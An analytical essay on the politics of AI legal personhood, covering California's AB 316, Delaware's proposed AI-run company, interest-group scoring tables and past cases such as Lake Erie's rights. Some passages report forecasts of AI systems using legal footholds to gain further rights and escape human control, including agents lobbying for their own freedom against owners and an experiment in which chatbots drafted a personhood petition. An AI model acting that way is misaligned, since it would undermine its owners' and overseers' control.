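A legislature can address accountability without deciding what an AI system is. California did so with AB 316, which Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* dates to 13 October 2025. In lawsuits over harm from an AI system, the law bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, or that they could not have foreseen it.

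AB 316 deals with Claggett's "the AI did it" defence more directly than an exclusion law would, and it contains nothing about souls or consciousness. But it does not remove a liability shield. If an AI-run delivery company injured a pedestrian in California, AB 316 would help the pedestrian win the case, but the company's capital could still limit how much the pedestrian collected.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft in Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in December 2026. That could help victims who cannot show that any human was at fault, the case that troubles Alexander and Caviola. Victims who could claim from a large developer would have less need for a separate AI entity with its own money. But the rule would also increase developers' potential losses, making a liability shield more attractive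 to them.

The draft has one Republican backer and is not yet law. The best-known objection to level 1 in the House so far is Comer's inquiry into Delaware's proposal.

Liability rules would cost AI companies money, so the industry has a reason to fight them that it lacked with the exclusion laws. The midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that its money may not be enough. According to Transformer's analysis, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring AI safety did well, but AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and in such a year a campaign group's record depends heavily on which party's candidates it backed. The industry's failure to secure a friendly Congress therefore doesn't prove that voters punished candidates for taking its money. The results are even weaker evidence about legal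 status, because the AI issues in the campaign were mostly jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

### Are the laws premature?

Alexander and Caviola share some of the opponents' fears, including the fear that AI voters could be copied, but argue that a ban on every kind of legal status also rules out the kinds that might protect people. Like Salib and Goldstein, they suggest that the threat of penalties might give an AI agent a reason to obey the law, though they concede that nobody yet knows whether this would work. They also object that legislators behind the newer bills confuse a company's legal status with a human being's, and are trying to settle by vote a scientific question on which experts disagree.

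They warn that such laws can be hard to undo. Formally, though, a legislature can repeal an exclusion law with an ordinary majority, and it would have to pass a new law to give AI systems any status even if no exclusion law existed. The immediate effect of these laws is to limit judges, who might otherwise extend personhood case by case. Someone who trusts legislatures more than courts with that decision could reasonably support an exclusion law for now. That argument doesn't support a clause declaring that AI systems cannot be conscious, because passing a law doesn't affect whether the declaration is true.

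Rost objects in The Regulatory Review that none of the laws includes a way to reconsider. He fears that officials will treat the question of AI minds as closed, and compares the laws to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the federal disease control agency from using funds to promote gun control. The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for such research fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. The comparison is imperfect, as Rost partly acknowledges, because the agency depended on Congress for its budget, while most research on AI minds takes place in companies and universities that an Idaho statute does not fund.

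He proposes two remedies. One is a sunset clause that would end a ban after ten years unless the legislature renewed it. The other would require a legislature to review its ban if a body such as the National Academies, which advises the US government on science, found that understanding of AI minds had materially changed. He also points to the United Kingdom, where a standing committee advises Parliament on animal sentience as the evidence develops.

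A sunset clause would end the ban after ten years unless opponents of AI personhood won another vote, perhaps against owners of AI-run companies who had become rich enough to lobby. Anyone who wanted the ban to end would only have to delay that vote. A review clause is less risky for opponents of personhood because it would leave the ban in force while legislators considered the evidence. Its weakness is that a legislature could hold the required review and then do nothing.

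## Would developers, users and advocates form one coalition?

Developers, attached users and AI-rights advocates are unlikely to form one coalition, because no level of legal status gives all three something they want. Developers could gain from level 1, but users and advocates would gain most at level 2, where developers start to lose. Several writers nevertheless expect growing pressure for AI rights, and some think it will come from the technology industry.

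### Three forecasts of mounting pressure

Jimmy Alfonso Licon, a philosopher at Arizona State University, expects democracies to handle the question of AI moral status badly, whichever answer is right. His Mises Wire article *The Public Choice Problem of AI Rights* starts from the fact that nobody can observe suffering or self-awareness directly. People infer them in one another from shared biology and familiar behaviour. With an AI system they have only the behaviour, and its designers profit from making it convincing. Licon therefore thinks the moral status of AI may stay uncertain indefinitely. A society could mistakenly treat a suffering being as property, or it could give legal protection and a hearing in court to an empty imitation, and bereavement leave to people who lose one.

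Voters have little reason to avoid either mistake. Like Caplan, Licon holds that a wrong political belief does a voter almost no harm, but he adds that a belief that offends the voter's own side can do much more. In the earlier referendum example, voting for the worse policy had an expected cost of a tenth of a cent, so disapproval from friends that the voter would pay just $1 to avoid would matter a thousand times more. Extreme views also signal loyalty better than moderate ones, which anyone might reach by following the evidence. Licon also argues that favourable rules benefit a few developers, advocacy groups and professional associations, while taxpayers bear the costs and other people's needs would get less attention.

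This argument gives more reason to expect distorted politics than to expect more rights for AI. Loyalty and convenient reasoning can help opponents just as much, and every state that has legislated on AI personhood so far has refused it. Voters have not yet divided into tribes either, since around four in ten Americans are unsure whether any AI system is sentient. The claim about concentrated gains has a bigger problem, because it puts developers and advocacy groups on the same side. Advocates would welcome a rule against deletion, but developers would have to pay for it.

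In an earlier article for *The Independent Review*, Licon predicted that "a major subset of voters" would lobby for their relationships with AI, whether or not AI systems had any moral standing. This prediction doesn't depend on developers. The GPT-4o protest fits it fairly well, since the protesters mostly defended their own access to the model. But they lobbied a company, and few asked for a law.

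Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, expects a "substantial push" for legal personhood from individuals, companies and AI systems themselves. Hoel and Aguirre think rising pressure is inevitable because the systems keep improving, companies design them to seem human, more people use them, and concern for their welfare is growing. They think the current bans in four states are unstable.

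They argue that almost any right would start a slide towards full personhood. In their view, rights exist partly to free their holder from control, so each one weakens human control of AI. They add that people see a person in a chatbot more readily than in a company, and that a chatbot can argue its own case. Some systems would then use whatever rights they had to obtain more, even if they were not conscious. Hoel thinks an AI system could gain rights sooner by running a company, because companies have acquired many of a person's rights over several centuries and the system would inherit them. It could, for example, give money to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on US elections.

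The shortcut is less direct than Hoel suggests. Under Delaware's draft, those rights would belong to the company, and its owner could replace the agent at any time. An AIC that paid a super PAC would normally add to its owner's influence, unless the owner had stopped monitoring it. UFAIR is the nearest case of AI systems pushing for themselves. The group says AI systems asked for its creation, according to the technology news site ITC.ua. But those systems ran on a model that OpenAI controlled, and their views are hard to separate from those of the people they talked to.

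In a policy brief published by the Institute for Family Studies, the lawyer Ehrett expects that personhood would entrench the firms that dominate the AI industry. A handful of companies control the computing power behind the leading systems, and he thinks they could appeal to the public as custodians of "helpless" AI. He also expects campaigners for AI to have "considerably greater capital" than the lawyers who tried to free chimpanzees.

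Yet Ehrett also describes an easier route for the companies, in which a court treats what a chatbot writes as the speech of the company that owns it. Because the company already has constitutional speech rights, it would get much of the protection it wanted, and the chatbot would legally remain a thing. Google spent two decades telling American courts that its search results were its own opinion, as Schneier notes, and it never needed to claim that its search engine was a person. The money Ehrett expects to back AI rights may instead fund arguments that leave AI systems at level 0.

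### Adding up the interests

The table below compares these forecasts using rough scores, from −2 for a group that would fight hard against a level to +2 for one that would fight hard for it. The weights represent political strength. All the numbers are invented to illustrate how the interests might combine.

| Group | Weight | Level 1: liability-bearing entity | Level 2: protections | Level 3: property and contract | Level 4: full personhood |
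|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3 | +2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Sellers of company forms | 2 | +2 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Attached users | 1 | 0 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Advocates | 1 | 0 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Opponents | 3 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Weighted total** | | **+7** | **−5** | **−7** | **−11** |

Each total is the sum of the groups' scores, with each score multiplied by the group's weight. At level 1, developers add 6 points and sellers 4, while opponents subtract 3, which leaves +7. Opponents score only −1 because some of them mainly want victims to be paid and could accept a well-funded entity. Advocates score 0 because they disagree about AI-run companies. At level 2, users and advocates together add 4 points, but developers subtract 3 and opponents 6. Only the liability-bearing entity has a positive total.

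Suppose attachment to companion systems spreads and users organise, so that the users' weight rises to 5 and the advocates' to 2. Level 2 then scores +5, because these two groups add 14 points while developers and opponents subtract 9. Level 3 falls just short at −1, and level 4 far short at −10. In this scenario, attached users would be stronger than the whole AI industry, though their main petition currently has fewer than 24,000 signatures.

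An AI-run company might cause a disaster whose victims cannot collect compensation. If, starting from the original weights, the scandal doubled the opponents' weight to 6 and lowered their score at level 1 to −2, the total for level 1 would fall from +7 to −2. One well-publicised failure could therefore defeat the only level that passes.

The developers' +2 at level 1 is also generous, since an ordinary subsidiary already gives them much of the same protection. If developers were indifferent, level 1 would score only +1 and would depend entirely on the sellers of company forms. Delaware looks closer to this case, because no large developer is known to have asked for the AIC. Level 1 can also attract politicians elsewhere. Brakel reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June 2026, though Milei admitted that letting AI systems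 use independent judgement carries real risks.

The opponents' weight of 3 may be too low. The laws passed so far came from Republican legislatures, but the left has its own objections. *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that the rich have long used corporate personhood to escape accountability and that technology investors now want to extend the idea to robots. Brakel also cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, while only 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Neither answer clearly fits someone who only wants to protect a system from mistreatment, so the poll is better evidence about levels 3 and 4 than about level 2.

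Adding up points also understates how easily a bill can be blocked. A legislature can kill a bill by ignoring it, and nine senators could block the AIC in Delaware, so a small positive total would often not be enough.

### Developers and advocates

At level 1, developers and some advocates could form the kind of alliance that Yandle described. A developer would want the liability shield, and legal scholars who worry about uncompensated victims could defend the same entity in public. The scholars would be more persuasive than the developer because they would have nothing to gain.

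Some critics believe that campaigners for AI rights already help companies avoid accountability. UFAIR has compared bans on AI personhood to laws that denied women the vote, and Brakel writes that such comparisons recast "corporate risk management as civil rights advocacy". Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, call robot rights a "smoke screen" that could protect companies from accountability. But Brakel points out that UFAIR wants a fuller form of personhood that includes political rights. A company that only wants protection from liability has no reason to want AIs to vote, so UFAIR would be an awkward partner.

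Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, are more directly suspicious of the industry and see early signs that some people in it want legal protection for AI. Anthropic recently banned abusive behaviour towards its models. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, backed the company's position, saying that "cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok". Anthropic has also reportedly lobbied the Vatican to reverse its view of AI consciousness. Naaman and Pasquale call Musk's position a calculated choice that would let powerful people create AI systems at will, protect them and blame them when something goes wrong.

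Anthropic's ban on abuse, like its other voluntary measures, gives its models no legal status. Musk's remark did not commit his company to anything. The reported lobbying of the Vatican would be more political, since religious belief motivates many opponents of AI personhood. Pope Leo XIV wrote in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that AI systems do not "bear responsibility for consequences", and he insisted that the people who design and deploy them stay accountable.

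If the Church changed its mind about consciousness, this would mainly weaken opposition at level 2, where Anthropic has something to lose as an owner. A company looking for a liability shield would have more reason to argue with the Pope about responsibility than about consciousness. The report, if accurate, therefore fits sincere concern for the models at least as well as it fits a plan to escape blame.

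Above level 1, developers and advocates would disagree over deletion. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* would let people suspend a dangerous system as long as they stored it, which is one possible compromise. A duty to store retired models would cost developers little, and Anthropic already preserves its released models voluntarily. Even if this compromise raised the developers' score at level 2 from −1 to 0, the total would still be negative, at −2, because opponents object to the principle and not to the cost of storage. The compromise wouldn't satisfy UFAIR either, which also wants an end to forced obedience.

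### Developers and users

Developers and attached users both have reason to oppose bans on companion products. One online petition, *Oppose the Extremes & choose regulation over outright ban of Human-like A.I*, asks for the right to buy and keep AI companions and the right to create and sell them. It has about 30 signatures. The rights it claims are for humans, including a right "to humanize our machines", so the machines would remain at level 0 even if a campaign like this succeeded.

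Companies seem able to protect their interests without users' help. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, describes technology companies trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Such exemptions protect revenue directly, while a public campaign by devoted users might threaten it by drawing attention to the emotional dependence that bereaved families complain about in court.

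A commercial bargain over retired models is easier to imagine. The #Keep4o Community proposed that OpenAI freeze GPT-4o and sell access with a daily limit, for instance 50,000 tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) for basic subscribers and 200,000 for premium ones. In its case file, the community called this "a business model", not charity. If an old model cost $5 million a year to run and the extra subscription were $10 a month, OpenAI would need about 42,000 subscribers to cover the cost. That is more people than signed the main petition but far fewer than the roughly 800,000 who were choosing GPT-4o each day. Such a deal would give users what they want by contract, so they would have even less reason to ask for a level 2 law.

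The main obstacle is users' distrust of developers. The #keep4o movement has accused OpenAI of "corporate gaslighting" and of using false promises to keep people subscribing over the 2025 holidays. It also blames Suleyman, at Microsoft, saying that the press began to treat users' grief as a mental illness with his August 2025 essay on AI that seems conscious. His opposition to AI rights offended these users even though they were not asking for such rights.

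### Users and advocates

Attached users and advocates look like the closest pair, because both would gain from level 2 and some people, such as UFAIR's founder, belong to both. The Community's case file also praises Anthropic for interviewing models before it retires them and for acknowledging risks to their welfare. Neither practice helps a user keep access, so at least some of the protesters seem to care about the model too.

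Far fewer people have signed the advocates' petition than the users'. *Stop the Silent Erasure of Digital Beings*, written in the name of UFAIR's chatbot Maya, calls for immediate protections against deletion and has 183 signatures. The main petition to save GPT-4o has about 130 times as many. Part of the gap is due to publicity that UFAIR never had, because GPT-4o was famous and had a fixed retirement date.

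The two groups also describe the same kind of system in incompatible ways. The #keep4o movement's press release calls GPT-4o a "sophisticated cognitive prosthetic" and a "public utility", while UFAIR's petition describes a similar system as a being with a right to exist. People own prosthetics, and most of the protesters' demands assume that someone will continue to own GPT-4o.

Their practical demands could conflict as well. The protesters want the model to be frozen or its weights to be released publicly. An advocate who thinks GPT-4o might be able to suffer could find both ideas alarming. Freezing the model would stop it from developing, and releasing the weights would let anyone copy it, retrain it or torment it in private. At level 3, a companion that owned its earnings and chose its own contracts could stop talking to the user who had campaigned for its freedom. The users' score of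 +1 at that level is based on the assumption that their companions would stay.

No joint campaign by users and advocates, or by either group with a developer, seems to have attracted public attention. Payments between them, or private help with drafting a bill, would be easier to miss. When the #keep4o movement sought outside support in February 2026, it addressed regulators, investors and news organisations. The best-documented partnership over any form of AI legal status is between Delaware and Norm Ai, a company that sells compliance software and does not represent companion users or campaign for AI rights.

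### Could a bundled bill hold them together?

Groups that want different things can still cooperate if legislators trade votes. A legislator who wants registration fees from AI-run companies might vote to protect AI systems from deletion, and in return a colleague who wants that protection might vote to allow those companies. Putting both measures in one bill prevents either side from securing the measure it wants and then voting against the other.

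Such a bundle might succeed, according to the scoring table. Adding the scores for levels 1 and 2 gives +1 for developers, +2 each for sellers, users and advocates, and −3 for opponents. With the original weights, the total is +2. Every group except the opponents would prefer the bundle to no law.

Developers would have little reason to offer the bundle, however. Level 1 scores +7 without any help from users or advocates, and developers get +2 from it alone but only +1 from the bundle. They would need a trade only if level 1 were failing, as it does after the scandal. But the scandal also strengthens opponents of both halves of the bill, so adding level 2 would lower the total from −2 to −13. With these numbers, the bundle can pass only when level 1 would pass alone.

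A coalition would also face practical obstacles. Delaware's constitution generally limits a bill to one subject, although a drafter might argue that AI entities are a single subject. Trading votes requires a legislator who cares enough about the other half to bargain for it, and nobody is known to have introduced the advocates' model legislation.

Developers could offer users a smaller concession by supporting a bill that combines level 1 with customer rights. Wu illustrates the protesters' demands with a request to keep GPT-4o available briefly so that the user could finish a piece of work and move elsewhere. The customer-rights half of the bill could require companies to give several months' notice before retiring a model. It would give the AI system no rights, so people who object to AI personhood would have no reason to oppose that half.

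The response to a California ballot measure backed by OpenAI suggests how such a bargain might be received. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act combined child-safety rules with limits on families' ability to sue. In March 2026, EPIC and a coalition that included child-safety advocates asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it was really designed to protect the company. This account comes from the measure's opponents, and the measure did not concern the legal status of AI. But a notice period in exchange for a liability shield would be a similar offer, and the protesters' most common demand was for OpenAI to be more accountable.

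Developers might do better to bargain with their opponents. Suppose a high minimum capital requirement cut the developers' score at level 1 from +2 to +1 but satisfied enough opponents to raise the opponents' score from −1 to 0. The total would stay at +7, and it would no longer fall if the opponents' weight doubled. Some opponents would refuse any such deal. Hoel and Aguirre, for instance, want AI systems to be registered and controlled by natural persons, with decisions that can be read in court. Delaware's draft already requires registration and a record of the agent's actions, but it leaves the agent in charge of the company. Opponents who mainly want victims to be paid could accept that, and they would not ask developers to stop deleting or retraining their models.

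## Once a limited status exists, does politics expand it or repeal it?

A limited legal status for AI would probably last and spread if it soon made money for people who could organise. It would be more vulnerable to repeal if voters noticed the people it harmed before it had gained rich defenders. Expansion would more likely mean more AI-run companies under looser rules (a wider level 1) than rights for AI systems, because level 1 mostly benefits owners, who would lose property if their systems gained rights.

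### How one law can lead to another

People who warn of a slippery slope often don't explain how the slide would happen. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) describes several ways it could. Volokh, a law professor, defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision that someone likes makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision that this person opposes. Even if the two decisions are easy to tell apart in principle, the risk depends on whether other voters and legislators will stop where that person would.

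A first law can make the next one cheaper. In Volokh's example, 20% of voters want no police cameras in the street, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. But 30% of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. A plan for cameras with face recognition would therefore get only 42% of the vote (70% of 60%), while plain cameras would get 56% (70% of 80%). Once the state has paid for plain cameras, adding face recognition costs almost nothing, so all 60% support it. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have then helped bring about face recognition, the outcome they most opposed.

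Delaware's AIC could have a similar effect. The state would have to set up a register of AI-run companies, standards for agents' records and a way to serve legal papers on a company without a human manager. After that, letting AICs deal with consumers would require little new administration. But lower costs matter only if many people already favour the larger step and are held back by the expense. That may be true of a wider level 1, but not of level 3. Fewer than a third of Americans support legal rights even for sentient AI, and there is no sign that administrative costs deter the rest.

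A law can also change what people believe. People with little time to study a question may reasonably take a law's existence as a sign that it is sound. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest when a swing group has no firm opinion, voters are pragmatic, they trust the legal system on the subject, and the question seems to need an expert. He calls these conditions plausible but unproven. The first and last apply to AI minds, since many Americans are unsure whether any AI system is sentient. Trust could be harder to win, because a law that looks like a favour to business persuades few people.

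People may also draw different lessons from the same law. Red-light cameras might lead voters to accept that the state may photograph lawbreakers, or that it may film everyone in public. Similarly, the AIC might lead them to believe that a company must answer for its software, or that software can be a person. The effect could equally favour opponents of AI legal status, because a state law declaring AI systems non-sentient might convince people who had no opinion that this is true.

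In a third mechanism, one law can lead to another by enlarging or enriching a group that wants the second, even if nobody changes their opinion. If Congress legalised marijuana sales but banned marijuana advertising, the new industry could use its money, employees and customers to fight the advertising ban. Owners of AI-run companies would probably want a lower capital minimum, fewer disclosures and permission to sell to consumers, and they would have more money to lobby for these changes than before the law passed.

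Finally, legislators rarely know how strong a lobby is, so they judge its strength by its last fight. When the House of Representatives passed a gun control bill in 1991, supporters announced that the National Rifle Association's hold on Congress was broken and expected further controls to follow. Volokh thinks such momentum is more likely to produce further laws if the winners have already said they want more. On AI, momentum currently favours exclusion. After Tennessee's lopsided vote, a legislator in another state would see little risk in sponsoring a copy. Passing the AIC would suggest that the other side can win too, particularly if a group such as UFAIR celebrated it as a first step.

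A limited status that most people would accept can fail because opponents fear a later law will expand it. A legislator who wants victims to be able to sue a well-funded AI company might still vote against the AIC to prevent AI systems from ever voting. A single bill could give each side something, for instance by allowing AICs while barring AI systems from owning property or voting, so that neither side looks like the clear winner. A constitutional limit would reassure opponents more, because a later majority could repeal the bans in an ordinary statute and keep the AICs.

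### Why people defend a law that no longer enriches them

Research on policy feedback gives examples of laws whose beneficiaries went on to defend them. After the American Civil War, pensions for Union veterans helped to increase the membership of the Grand Army of the Republic, the main veterans' organisation, which then set up a committee in Washington to lobby over pensions. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found a similar pattern in Social Security, the federal pension programme. It gave older Americans more income, free time in retirement and a shared reason to vote, and they became some of its most effective defenders. Paul Pierson, another political scientist, added that people make long-term plans around a law, such as when to retire, so changing it becomes more disruptive every year.

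These were huge programmes that paid benefits people could easily trace to the government. A trial with a hundred AICs would create a much smaller group of beneficiaries, although they might be richer. A level 2 law that helped people keep their AI companions would benefit more people, but they might defend it only quietly because of the stigma around such relationships.

People may defend a law even after it stops producing profits. Tullock (1975) described a "transitional gains trap", arguing that a government privilege often produces a large gain only at the start. People who join the industry later do no better than anyone else, but they would lose heavily if the privilege ended. According to the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock's main example was the taxi medallion, a permit to run a cab.

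If a city limits the number of taxi medallions, each one brings in extra income, and buyers bid up its price until they earn only a normal return. The first owners keep the gain. A driver who later spends their savings on a medallion earns an ordinary living, but would be ruined if the city let anyone drive a cab. *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (Kay, 2004) points out that phasing the limit out slowly doesn't solve the problem, because few people would buy an asset certain to lose value. Dublin reduced established operators' losses by giving them new licences, which they could sell to newcomers.

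Competitors can sometimes get around a privilege that politicians are afraid to repeal. Uber and similar services took passengers from New York's cabs without buying medallions, and medallions lost most of their value although the city had not abolished them. Kay had earlier called the harm from such schemes irreversible, which was too strong.

An AIC could become an asset of this kind. The draft bill prepared for the Delaware General Assembly lets an owner sell its whole interest in an AIC to another eligible owner. Suppose an exemption from a licensing rule adds $50,000 a year to an AIC's profits. Buyers who want a 10% return and expect the exemption to last would pay an extra $500,000 for the company. The seller would keep that sum, the buyer would earn an ordinary return, and repeal would cost the buyer $500,000.

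The price would rise this much only if newcomers could not easily get the same exemption. If Delaware allowed anyone to register, competition would push profits down. But open registration might not remove the resistance to repeal, as Tullock showed in *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (1986). The first graduates of South Carolina's state university did well because degrees were scarce. More students then enrolled, until a typical student gained nothing by choosing university over work. Students already enrolled would still have lost if the university had closed. Owners who had built software and signed contracts around an AIC would be in the same position.

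However, closing the university would have helped earlier graduates by making their degrees scarce again. Established AIC owners might likewise support a law that stopped new registrations but left their own companies alone. Delaware's draft tries to prevent owners from claiming a right to such treatment by allowing the legislature to repeal the law at any time for every AIC.

### How a law can lose its supporters

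Laws can also weaken their own support. In 2015 the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways this happens, all of which could affect AI-run companies.

Organised groups may suffer unexpected losses. Human-run delivery firms might lose business to AI-run rivals that have no managers to pay, or insurers might find that one faulty model caused accidents at hundreds of companies in the same week. Both groups already have trade associations, so they could object quickly.

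Politicians may also publicise the losses, because voters tend to react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. A campaign advertisement about an injured pedestrian who could collect only a fifth of their damages would be more effective than one about a thousand suppliers who had received slightly cheaper deliveries. Third, a better alternative, such as the developer liability in the draft SAFE AI Act, may appear and weaken the case for keeping AICs.

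A policy can lose supporters without being repealed. Farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups at first welcomed the European Union's support for biofuels, which are made from crops and other plant matter. Some of them turned against the policy once its effects on food prices and land use became clearer, and the EU reduced its support but did not abolish it. A scandal over an AIC might similarly lead to a higher capital minimum or compulsory insurance.

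### Would AI-run companies lobby for their owners or for AI systems?

Level 3, at which a system owns property itself, totaled −7 in the scoring table for the five existing groups. Suppose level 1 created a sixth group, AI-run companies, that scored level 3 at +2. The total would become −7 + 2*w*, where *w* is the new group's weight. Level 3 would pass if *w* exceeded 3.5, which is more than the weight of 3 that developers and opponents each have.

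This result depends on whom the companies would lobby for. If they lobbied for their owners, they would score level 3 at about −2, because the owners would lose the assets and the earnings. With a weight of 3.5, they would lower the total from −7 to −14. If the companies were divided and had a combined weight of 5, those lobbying for the AI systems' interests would need more than 85% of that weight for level 3 to pass.

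The same group could easily protect level 1. In the earlier example, a scandal reduced level 1 from +7 to −2. AI-run companies that scored it at +2 would need a weight just over 1 to make the total positive again, about the weight given to attached users, who could not persuade OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. The weights are invented, but they show why a modest lobby might save the companies' legal form and still be far too weak to win rights for their managers.

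Under Delaware's draft, an AIC would be much more likely to lobby for its owner than for its own freedom. It could do whatever was "necessary or convenient" for its stated purpose, which for many businesses could include hiring a lobbyist. But the owner writes the statement of purpose, and if the company strayed from it, the owner could lose the liability shield and a court could dissolve the company. The owner would therefore have a strong reason to replace an agent that spent company money campaigning for its own freedom.

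Managers sometimes use a company's influence for themselves. In the 1980s executives persuaded many US states to pass laws against hostile takeovers, which protected the executives' jobs and could keep shareholders from getting a good price for their shares. Those shareholders were numerous and scattered, whereas an AIC has a single owner who can dismiss the manager at once. The owner's control would be weaker if they had thousands of AICs and seldom read their records.

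Agents could also make lobbying very cheap. In 2023 Nay, who now promotes the AIC, published a test in which a language model judged whether bills in Congress mattered to particular companies and drafted letters asking the bills' sponsors to change them. If every AIC could send such letters for a few cents, legislators would receive many more and would probably give each one less attention. Agents cannot vote, and donations, jobs and votes would remain harder to produce than letters.

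The opinion essay *AI, Strategic Misalignment, and Paths to Legal Autonomy* predicts that an AI system would use any legal foothold, however small, to obtain another. The system could do this through lawsuits, human proxies, draft bills or a company of its own. The essay describes an informal experiment in which the author asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini how they would pursue greater legal recognition if they wanted it. Each proposed full legal personhood, though they also judged that goal too ambitious. They later agreed on a strategy and drafted a court petition. Because the author supplied the goal, the experiment shows that the systems could do the legal work but not that they wanted the result.

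An owner might also campaign for AI rights. The draft allows AICs to be non-profit, so under a permanent law with open registration, an advocacy group could own one whose stated purpose was to seek level 3. The agent would then lobby for AI systems with its owner's approval. But it would depend on donations from people who already supported the cause, so the law would give advocates a new way to lobby but little extra money.

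The history of corporations also suggests that owners, more than managers, determine which rights a company seeks. *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (Scherer, 2016) says that companies first became legal persons because this encouraged investment, and that they gained further rights and duties over time to serve other economic and social goals. Corporate rights have grown a great deal, but a hired chief executive still doesn't own the company.

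### How Europe dropped "electronic persons"

In 2017, the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 for a resolution that listed electronic personhood as one option for compensating people harmed by robots, alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, led the work on it, and some manufacturers reportedly supported a separate status for robots. The resolution created no rights, because normally only the European Commission can propose EU laws.

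In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against the idea. One of the leading signatories, the French law scholar Nathalie Nevejans, had already advised against the idea in a study for the Parliament. The letter argued that the proposal exaggerated what robots could do. It said that a status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, while one modelled on companies would need people behind the robot to represent and direct it. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who also signed, accused manufacturers of trying to escape responsibility for their machines.

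The Commission published its AI strategy later that month without proposing the new status. The letter probably didn't cause this, since officials must have written most of the strategy before it arrived. Parliament changed course in October 2020. It voted 626 to 25 for a resolution, led by the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, which stated that AI systems have no legal personality and do not need it. Parliament asked instead that operators of high-risk systems be strictly liable and required to carry insurance.

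Parliament could easily drop the idea of electronic personhood because nobody owned an electronic person, no company had raised money for one, and no lawyer had built a practice on the status. Insurance also offered another way to compensate victims. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what happens once a status exists. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor argue that later EU laws on data privacy, liability and cybersecurity now reinforce one another as obstacles to AI personhood, making a revival harder. They also argue that courts are unlikely to grant it without legislation.

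Parliament's preferred alternative has not become law either. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A revised product liability directive covers software, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It will help some victims, but it does not create the insurance scheme that Parliament requested.

### How Ohio overruled Toledo

Lake Erie's rights, unlike electronic personhood, briefly became law. In August 2014 toxic algae in the lake left more than 400,000 people in and around Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for about three days. Residents formed Toledoans for Safe Water and, with help from the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund, put a Lake Erie Bill of Rights on the ballot. The bill gave the lake a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and let residents sue on its behalf. About 61% of voters approved it in February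 2019, although turnout was very low. The oil company BP had given roughly $300,000 to the campaign against it.

Drewes Farms, a family farm business that feared lawsuits over its fertiliser, went to federal court the next day, and the state of Ohio joined the case on its side. In July 2019, before the court had ruled, Ohio's legislature added a clause to the state budget barring anyone from suing on behalf of nature. Emails later made public showed that the Ohio Chamber of Commerce had asked for the clause. A federal judge struck down the Lake Erie Bill of Rights in February 2020 for being too vague and exceeding the city's powers, and Toledo dropped its appeal that spring.

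A large, scattered group had won a single vote, but farmers and businesses could keep lobbying and suing afterwards. Nobody earned money from the lake's new rights, so no industry had a financial reason to defend them. Opponents could also turn to the state legislature, which can overrule a city. Congress could likewise overrule Delaware and block AI-run companies, even if every official in the state wanted them.

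| Case | Who stood to make money | Who could see a loss | End date | Role of other governments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability company | Owners, mainly through lower taxes | Few people at first | None | Other states copied it | Spread to every state |
| Electronic persons | Possibly manufacturers, but none yet held the status | Possible future victims | Never became law | The Commission did not propose it | Parliament rejected it |
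| Lake Erie Bill of Rights | Nobody directly | Farmers and other businesses | None | The state overruled the city | Ended within about a year |
| Artificial Intelligence Company | Owners, lawyers, registration firms | Nobody yet | 36 months after enactment | States could copy it, and Congress could block it | Still a proposal |

The three past cases fit the theories fairly well. The status that made money for its users spread, while the other two had no paying beneficiaries and lost to organised critics. But three cases cannot prove a rule, and these differ in many other ways.

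### What this means for Delaware's test

If Delaware's bill became law in mid-2027, it would expire in mid-2030. Delaware would elect a governor and many of its legislators in November 2028, so the officials who decided whether to extend the programme might not be those who started it.

The expiry date would greatly help opponents. Repealing a permanent law would take 11 of the 21 senators, 21 of the 41 representatives and usually the governor's signature. Under the sunset clause, AICs end unless the legislature extends them. An extension would probably need the same three-fifths majority as the original bill, so nine senators could stop it. The clause does not guarantee that AICs will end, though. Congress has repeatedly renewed tax breaks it had called temporary, and each deadline gives the beneficiaries another occasion to lobby.

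The beneficiaries would be few but well placed. According to Spotlight Delaware, the bill's main author described the liability shield as the incentive to enter the sandbox, so participating companies would have a clear privilege to defend. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, applicants would have to describe any commitments that would outlast the test, and fulfil them or find someone else to do so. This protects customers, but it also gives the companies allies. A manufacturer that relied on an AIC for its deliveries until 2032 might ask legislators to keep the AIC running. Delaware's lawyers and the Secretary of State's office would want an extension too, even if the first companies had earned very little.

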